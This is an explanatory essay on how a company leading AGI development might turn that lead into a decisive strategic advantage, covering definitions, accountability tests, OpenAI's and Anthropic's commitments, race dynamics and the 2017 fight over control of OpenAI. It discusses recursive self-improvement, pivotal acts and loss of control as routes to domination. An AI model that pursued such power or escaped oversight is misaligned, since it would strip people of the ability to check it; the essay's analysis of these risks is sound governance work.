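# From leading AGI development to holding a decisive strategic advantage

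## What it means to lead, to control deployment and to hold a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority, in technology or anything else, large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it is now common in the debate about who should build advanced artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some of them were founded on the belief that it matters who builds it first. A company that succeeded might gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

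A company's power depends on three conditions that people often confuse when they talk of "winning the race to AGI". A company leads if it has the most capable model. It controls deployment if it decides who may use a model, for what purpose and on what terms. It holds a decisive strategic advantage if it can impose its will on everyone else. A company can easily meet some of these conditions without the others. If it publishes its best model for anyone to download, it may lead, but it has given up control of deployment. A company in fourth place can control the deployment of its own model as fully as the leader does. And a company can lead and control deployment while still being subject to the courts and tax authorities of the country it works in, as is roughly the case for the leading companies today.

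As of December 2026, the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include Anthropic under Dario Amodei, OpenAI under Sam Altman and Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk's Grok models compete with theirs, and Microsoft develops its own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei added that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far the democracies can slow down.

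### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

There is no agreed test for AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 1997 definition from writing on international security required systems to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system that did every desk job well but could not run a factory might meet METR's description but not the 1997 definition.

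This vagueness affects how companies announce AGI. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that no contract depended on the term any longer. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had given it contractual force. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

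Researchers were no closer to agreement. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. So outsiders cannot date "reaching AGI first", and a company that promises to behave differently once AGI exists has considerable control over when that promise takes effect.

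Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. This definition covers both how broad a system is and how good it is, which Musser separates and talk about AGI tends to blend. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the page presenting Bostrom's book, warns that the fate of people could come to depend on machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Altman and Brockman treat superintelligence as a matter of degree. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they now want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent such systems get, with safeguards in place before each step up.

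The route from leading AGI development to a decisive strategic advantage that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale notes that earlier writers imagined programs rewriting themselves from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Because today's models need long training runs, Pimpale expects this to take months to years, which would leave time for several projects to accelerate at once.

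Amodei has said that Anthropic's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Altman has set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI help with AI research compounds only if each model speeds up the work on its successor by more than the remaining research gets harder.

### The lead and the control of deployment

A lead is best measured as the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's best model, even if the developer has not released it.

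Most people use a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents, so the developer can turn a customer away, forbid a use or withdraw the model altogether. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected users, and a government may help select them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the trained parameters that make it work, and run it themselves, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Publishing the weights therefore spreads power but removes a safeguard, and people who worry mainly about concentrated power tend to disagree with those who worry mainly about misuse over whether that is worthwhile.

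A developer can also use a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system does valuable work even though the public has no access to it. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals, and may let a model read the company's private code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used this way.

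Leading and controlling deployment reinforce each other most directly in internal deployment. An internal model generates almost none of the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public one does, so outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them. Yet the internal model may be helping to build the next public one. Kwon and Casper put internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because decisions that no outsider can examine determine what the public gets later, and when. A company that releases nothing for a year may have spent that year using its best model on its own research.

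### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group. Being the richest company in the world would fall well short of this. So would the ability to do terrible damage, since domination may require being safe from attack as well as being able to threaten it, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes.

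Later writers mostly have states in mind as holders of a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the holder as a leading superpower that can neutralise any adversary quickly and cheaply, then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" indefinitely, though the paper calls it deeply uncertain whether this is technically possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says the technology would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Unlike a superpower, a company has no army, and its data centres stand on some government's territory, so it would have to overcome that government or win control of it before it could dominate other governments.

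Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on what rivals can do. One that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this for AI with a ladder of capability levels. Suppose everyone starts at level 1 and one developer reaches level 10. That developer might overwhelm a rival still at level 1 but have no decisive edge over a rival at level 9. No benchmark score, however high, could therefore show that a company holds a decisive strategic advantage, which is why Bostrom's argument depends on the gap between projects. The gap in capability may not match the gap in time. If progress accelerates steeply enough, a project that started just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

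The lead a team needs also depends on how small it is relative to the rest of the world. In a reply that Grace published with the summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This gives a rough sense of the lead required, but the arithmetic is crude (it turns $1 billion of effort into the equivalent of $10 trillion). It also assumes that the team competes by producing things, while theft or force might require a smaller lead.

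Grace adds that all the copies of an AI system might together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people could control different copies. Control of deployment therefore affects the advantage, since a developer that sells its best model to anyone who will buy it gives up part of its edge with each sale, which it would avoid by keeping the model for itself.

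Bostrom also distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

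The early Cold War shows that a state can have a military advantage without using it. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the deaths it would cause. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder plausibly has the political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. That condition makes sense for predicting wars. It works less well for judging a company, because a board can replace a chief executive who would never use such power with one who would. Bostrom's definition counts the advantage as decisive even if its current holder would not use it.

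A decisive advantage could also exist without a war. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for a single drastic step by which the first holder of very powerful AI stops everyone else from building it. Supporters of such a step want it for safety, but the holder would have to overrule every other developer and government at once.

Bostrom thought a singleton could do good, for example by ending arms races, but he also wrote that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A badly run state today may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or face intervention by other countries. These checks would disappear under a singleton because it would have no neighbours.

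### Outside accountability

A company can slip free of outside checks long before it could dominate the world, so it helps to have a standard that applies earlier. The political scientist Mark Bovens supplies one. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) carries the same elements over to AI. For a company building AGI they become three tests:

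- Can people outside the company find out what it is doing?
- Can they demand reasons for it?
- Can they stop it or penalise it?

Publishing information satisfies at most the first of these. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of sanctions. The sanction can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a different body may impose it. For example, an ombudsman may expose waste and parliament then act on it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* adds that both sides have to recognise the forum's authority to judge, which is where a purely voluntary arrangement is weakest.

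An invented company, Larkfield, shows how a developer can pass the first test but fail the third. It announces that its newest model can do the work of its whole research staff, publishes the model's test results, and lets an independent laboratory confirm them. It then says it will keep the model for its own use. Newspapers report all this accurately. But no regulator can halt the project, no law imposes a fine on it, and the laboratory can only publish its concerns.

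Bovens treats accountability mainly as something that happens after the fact, although he allows that a forum may hold a veto. That approach works less well for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a decision cannot be reversed, control exists only if somebody can prevent or limit it beforehand, and a fine would be little use against a company already beyond the reach of whoever imposed it. This is why "stop" appears alongside "penalise". Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything".

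The tests are also relevant to the decisive advantage itself. Pimpale observes that some capabilities work only while they stay secret. For example, a hidden drone swarm helps an AI company only if the state does not know about it. Discovering such a plan may be most of the defence against it, provided that whoever discovers it can act in time.

### Three views and the questions between them

People hold three broad views about a company that leads in AGI. One is that a careful developer should reach AGI first, because the leader can set the standard for safety and steer the technology to benefit everyone. Another is that a developer far enough ahead could use its best models to strengthen its position until nobody outside the company had any control over it. The third is that competitors and governments would limit the power of even a clear leader.

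The disagreement comes down largely to five questions:

- What do the leaders of these companies say should happen after AGI, and who do they think should decide?
- Can a lead of months become a decisive strategic advantage?
- Who decides which models come out, and who gets to use them?
- Do company missions and corporate structures bind the people in charge when keeping to them is costly?
- Can governments and outside evaluators overrule a leading developer that does not want to stop?

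## The case for a careful company getting there first

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say that AGI could end in disaster, yet both companies are trying to build it. Their leaders argue, roughly, that somebody will build AGI whether or not any particular company takes part, and that the possible builders differ in how careful they are and in what they want from the technology. They conclude that a careful builder should be at the front, where it can do safety research on the most capable models, set standards that other companies copy, and spread the benefits.

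This argument doesn't require believing that AGI is safe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a careful company leads, and 30% if a careless one does, could still favour building. But the argument does require that who builds AGI makes a real difference to the risk, a premise Amodei (2026) defends at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that developing AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. A criminal's ability to use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well staff can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

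### Someone other than Google

OpenAI grew out of the claim that nobody could prevent AI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and said the project would comply with and support all regulation. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

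Altman did not explain in it why he thought AI was unstoppable or what Google would do wrong. Musk was blunter when he told Greg Brockman in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was describing a competitor, in an exchange about how much to pay recruits.

On 24 June 2015, Altman set out how he would govern the project. It would try to build general AI before anyone else did, for the purpose of "individual empowerment". He proposed a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

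Almost everyone can agree to use a technology for the good of the world, so control matters most in the unclear cases, and Altman proposed leaving those to five wealthy men with no outside oversight. The safeguards he planned were all internal. To limit conflicts of interest, the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team would probably not sit on the board. By November he also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But the five-man board was only an early proposal, and OpenAI launched that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

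OpenAI's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2015) said that, once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". It also said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, in the version now on OpenAI's website, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the text on launch day, has "as is possible safely", and Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quotes the same words. The word "safely" matters because somebody has to judge what is safe to distribute, and whoever does so has some control of deployment.

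In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its research director, considered what would happen if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought that publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he said, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". His cofounder Elon Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI took a milder position in public. On an early mission page, it said it would never keep information private for private benefit, but expected to create formal processes to withhold technology for safety reasons.

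OpenAI's founders had two different ideas about safety. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which is a reason to spread the technology widely. Sutskever's reasoning favours having a trusted group hold the technology back. A company can act on both ideas while its models are weak, but it increasingly has to choose between them as it gets closer to AGI. By 2017 the founders were arguing over which of them might end up with too much control.

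### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI turned these ideas into public commitments in its Charter, which Willison (2026), a software developer who has traced the company's changing language about AGI, dates to April 2018. The mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is a much stronger commitment than to "help", because a company could ensure that outcome only if it had some hold over everyone else who built AGI. OpenAI softens the commitment by adding that it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work aids others to achieve the same result. It therefore does not have to build AGI first, but it judges its own success and gives no measure of benefit that an outsider could apply.

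OpenAI next promises in its Charter "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. This governs how OpenAI will use its control over deployment but doesn't limit how much control it may acquire. OpenAI also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" allows some concentration, and a defender would say it has to, because a company must be able to withhold a dangerous model to be a careful steward of it. But the Charter gives no examples of due or undue concentration and no procedure for telling them apart, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether its own power was undue.

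OpenAI then declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another's interest, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can usually sue a bad trustee, but OpenAI names nobody who could enforce the duty on humanity's behalf. The company also expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, but it names no outsider to judge whether it has done so.

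Under the heading of technical leadership, OpenAI says it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gives no further argument, although its case for building AGI depends on this claim. A group that could influence AGI just as well through research papers and lobbying would not need to build it.

OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

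This promise is a serious attempt to deal with the danger of racing, and keeping it would require a great sacrifice. But it leaves every judgement to OpenAI, which would have to decide whether the rival had good values, whether it took safety seriously, how likely it was to succeed, and what counted as success, when nobody agrees on a test for AGI. If OpenAI's staff put the rival's chance at 45%, or thought its safety work weak, the promise would not apply, and no outsider could show that they were wrong. People who started a company because they distrusted the leading developer are also unlikely to trust the next one.

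Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's commitments on 26 April 2026 in *Our principles*. He keeps the mission, including the word "ensure", but adds that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he prefers the latter. He says key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". This is very different from the five-man board of 2015, though Altman does not identify a democratic body or say what would happen if it disagreed with OpenAI.

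Altman neither repeats nor withdraws the promise to stop and assist. He writes instead that OpenAI expects to collaborate at times with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts until they have solved serious safety problems. He also does not repeat that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge. Desmarais (2026), comparing the old and new texts for Euronews, concludes that the company now cares less about AGI and more about a broad rollout of its technology. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman offers users access but does not mention a range of competing providers. Someone who rents a powerful model gains a capability, but OpenAI still controls deployment.

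Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. OpenAI has revised its stated aims many times. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that "safely" disappeared from the mission statement when the company restructured. Whether or not OpenAI has kept its promises, its ability to rewrite them lets it change the standard by which others judge it.

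### DeepMind's aim and Anthropic's

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with a simpler aim, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The benefits would come from the capability itself, so the aim didn't require beating a rival, and few serious competitors existed at the time. OpenAI's founders made the case for getting there first five years later, with DeepMind as the company to overtake.

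Anthropic has given the most detailed reasons for working at the frontier. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says that a major reason it exists is that safety research has to use frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AIs debate each other so that a person can judge the answers, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

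That last reason means the company's success could lead to a halt. Anthropic says it does not know whether making AI safe will be easy, hard or impossible. If it is impossible, Anthropic sees its role as gathering the evidence and warning others. A laboratory with only weak models would find it harder to persuade anyone.

These reasons justify being near the front, but they are much weaker reasons for being first. Anthropic said in 2023 that it worried excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier", but a company three months behind the leader could study nearly the same dangers. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described the choice as a balancing act. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research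 before offering it to the public.

Amodei's recent essays put more weight on influence over other companies. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt it. When a recruit says that some practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, since good researchers are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection of a strategy he designed.

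Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, although it works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in November he added that such states must not build it first. That is a reason for companies in democracies to stay ahead of China, but it does not favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google.

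### Which premises concern the world and which concern the company

"Somebody will build it anyway" may mean that one company cannot prevent AGI by staying out, which is easy to believe when several well-funded companies are already competing. Or it may make the stronger claim that nobody can prevent AGI, including governments. A company deciding whether to join needs only the weaker claim. The stronger one matters when the company decides what to ask of governments, because if governments could stop everyone, a careful company might do more good by lobbying for that than by building.

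In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the stronger claim, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now thinks companies and governments can slow the work down together. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were so simple that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two would be worth having. But if governments can control the speed of development, it is less obvious that they could never stop it.

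The remaining premises are that the company is more careful than its rivals, will stay that way once it has investors and a lead to protect, and will recognise when it ought to stop. Evidence about the technology cannot establish any of these. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, finds no discussion of incentives in the essay, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but still thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, since he is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

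In 2019, on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure for raising more capital, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company" in *The OpenAI Mission*. They wrote that companies create a great deal of value but can do damage "if not properly checked", as cigarette makers have. They were explaining why safeguards are needed before AGI exists, but the same reasoning applies to the company that builds it.

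### When every rival reasons the same way

A company can be right that it is more careful than its rival and still increase the risk of catastrophe by joining the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful developer joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to about 16.7%. But competition leaves less time for testing. If that adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 21.7%, above the 20% risk if the careful developer had stayed out. If the newcomer is no more careful than its rival, any hurry increases the risk.

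Every developer can reason this way, and each is likely to cast itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders entered the field because they distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to worry about and made it slightly more likely that somebody would build AGI anyway.

The launch of ChatGPT suggests how quickly this can happen. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Anthropic had not yet released Claude, so it hurried a competitor even while keeping its model back. The account depends on anonymous sources, and OpenAI would presumably have launched a chatbot eventually.

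A careful company's reasons for joining the race can also be reasons not to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if a responsible developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

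*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. OpenAI has a similar incentive under its promise to assist a rival, since it too judges whether its own commitment has been triggered.

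Anthropic now promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. The promise applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, restrains OpenAI only when someone else is ahead. If the two companies were level, each could reasonably conclude that its own promise did not apply. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its close competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

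### How the companies' leaders reply

Amodei replies that a careful company changes how its rivals behave, which the arithmetic above left out. Suppose the newcomer's example lowered the careless developer's underlying risk from 20% to 12%. The overall risk would then be about 16%, even with the extra 5 points for hurry, and joining would have been right. So the disagreement is largely about whether a careful company improves its rivals more than it hurries them. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence that it improves them, and the ChatGPT episode is evidence that it hurries them, but neither is enough to measure the effect. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

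He also accepts that setting a good example is no longer enough. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments help companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Common limits would remove the main reason not to slow down, which is that a company that slows down alone could lose its place to a less careful rival. Karpf objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants governments to require every company to do the testing Anthropic already does. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still make the industry safer.

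Anthropic's own policy says it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to govern all the frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are riskier.

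## The case that the first company could escape accountability

A company could set out to make AGI benefit everyone and end up answering to nobody, even if none of its leaders wanted power for its own sake. It would only have to make a series of decisions that each looked better for the mission than the alternative. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The company wants to ensure that AGI turns out well, so it needs some control over how people use AGI, including AGI that others build.
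2. It can have that control only if it leads, because a company that is behind cannot set terms for the ones ahead.
3. To keep its lead, it tells outsiders less and uses its best model for its own research before selling it.
4. Whenever this makes the company harder to oversee, its leaders can appeal to the mission, since the alternative is a less careful company in front.
5. Eventually the lead is so large that no customer, rival, court or government can make the company stop.

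A careful company may want control because making its own model safe does not protect anyone from a careless company. It could get much the same protection by supporting a law that binds every developer, including itself, which would leave control with legislators and judges. It could also aim lower, as OpenAI's Charter does by counting helping others reach its goal as success.

OpenAI's founders were attracted early on to the idea of a commanding lead. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever listed what the organisation needed to build safe AGI. One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Whoever sets those conditions sets them for everyone, which is a reason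 to seek a commanding lead. This reasoning fails if a company can influence the others from second place, for example by inventing a safety method that they all adopt, or if several developers stay so close together that none can dictate terms. It also fails if the leader hands over control in time. Nine days after Sutskever's email, Greg Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company and finally to "Government project (when: ??)".

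A leading company has both commercial and safety reasons to keep its models secret. A model that is very good at breaking into computers should not go on general sale, and a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up the research of any rival who bought it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason led the company to withhold a model. The need for funding is a reason against secrecy, however, because a company that sells nothing has to raise the money from investors. Musk told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A company could also protect its lead by withholding models from sale while still letting outsiders examine them.

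The appeal to the mission may be the hardest argument for people inside the company to resist. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that its mission would "increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near". He meant that OpenAI should deserve people's trust, and he wanted it to try to stay a nonprofit and to be unwilling to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But people who are confident of their mission can use it to excuse one exception after another, because each small loss of oversight seems less bad than losing to somebody worse. A limit can prevent this if the company accepts it in advance and somebody else enforces it.

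The last claim, that nobody could stop the company, is the most doubtful. It depends on how large a lead can grow and on whether the company could operate without all the people who might refuse to cooperate.

### The fight over control of OpenAI

In 2017, when OpenAI was still training software to play video games, its founders argued about who would control AGI. By that summer they had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. Musk, who was giving most of the money, agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. They negotiated for about six weeks in August and September over who would own and run it.

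Musk wanted most of the equity and the role of chief executive. According to DW, Altman later testified that an early number was 90%. By 4 September, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, was telling Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a share between 50% and 60%. The others' non-negotiable demand, which Zilis had passed on to Musk in late August, was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

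On 13 September Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever holding three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, the least he would be comfortable with. If everyone else they had invited opposed the founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

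Under this plan, Musk's control would have faded only if he and his appointees allowed it. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out, and Musk would have appointed four.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting the proposed structure. But on 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of them both, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, because taking their own success seriously had seemed "so hubristic". They told Musk that the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated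 the role.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". They said it was therefore a bad idea to adopt a structure under which "you could become a dictator if you chose to" when a different one could avoid the danger. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was on track to build AGI "the company will be much more important than any individual". A resignation that would cripple a small laboratory might hardly matter to a company about to build AGI.

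They also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the negotiation because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they could not tell what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Yet they credited him with standing his ground against Musk when they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control. They blamed themselves for that, since they had been thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years.

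Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. "Discussions are over," he wrote. He left the board the following February.

Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk would keep his control as AGI came closer "despite current intent to the contrary". They allowed that he might sincerely intend to give it up, and they did not accuse him of planning a dictatorship. They feared what the structure would let him do if he changed his mind. Their doubts about Altman made it harder to think that choosing a different leader would solve the problem.

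### What the witnesses said in 2026

The four founders testified about these weeks at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Altman said that one reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). He testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). He also testified that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman believed that Musk wanted long-term control and would have had it under the structure Musk proposed (Quartz, 2026).

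Brockman testified that the equity mattered but that Musk's wish for control was the problem they could not solve. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports his account of an August 2017 meeting at which Musk became so angry that Brockman thought Musk might hit him. Brockman recalled Musk saying that Hassabis should not be the "Dictator of AGI", and said he had felt that Musk should not be either. Sutskever was milder, saying that he had admired Musk but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

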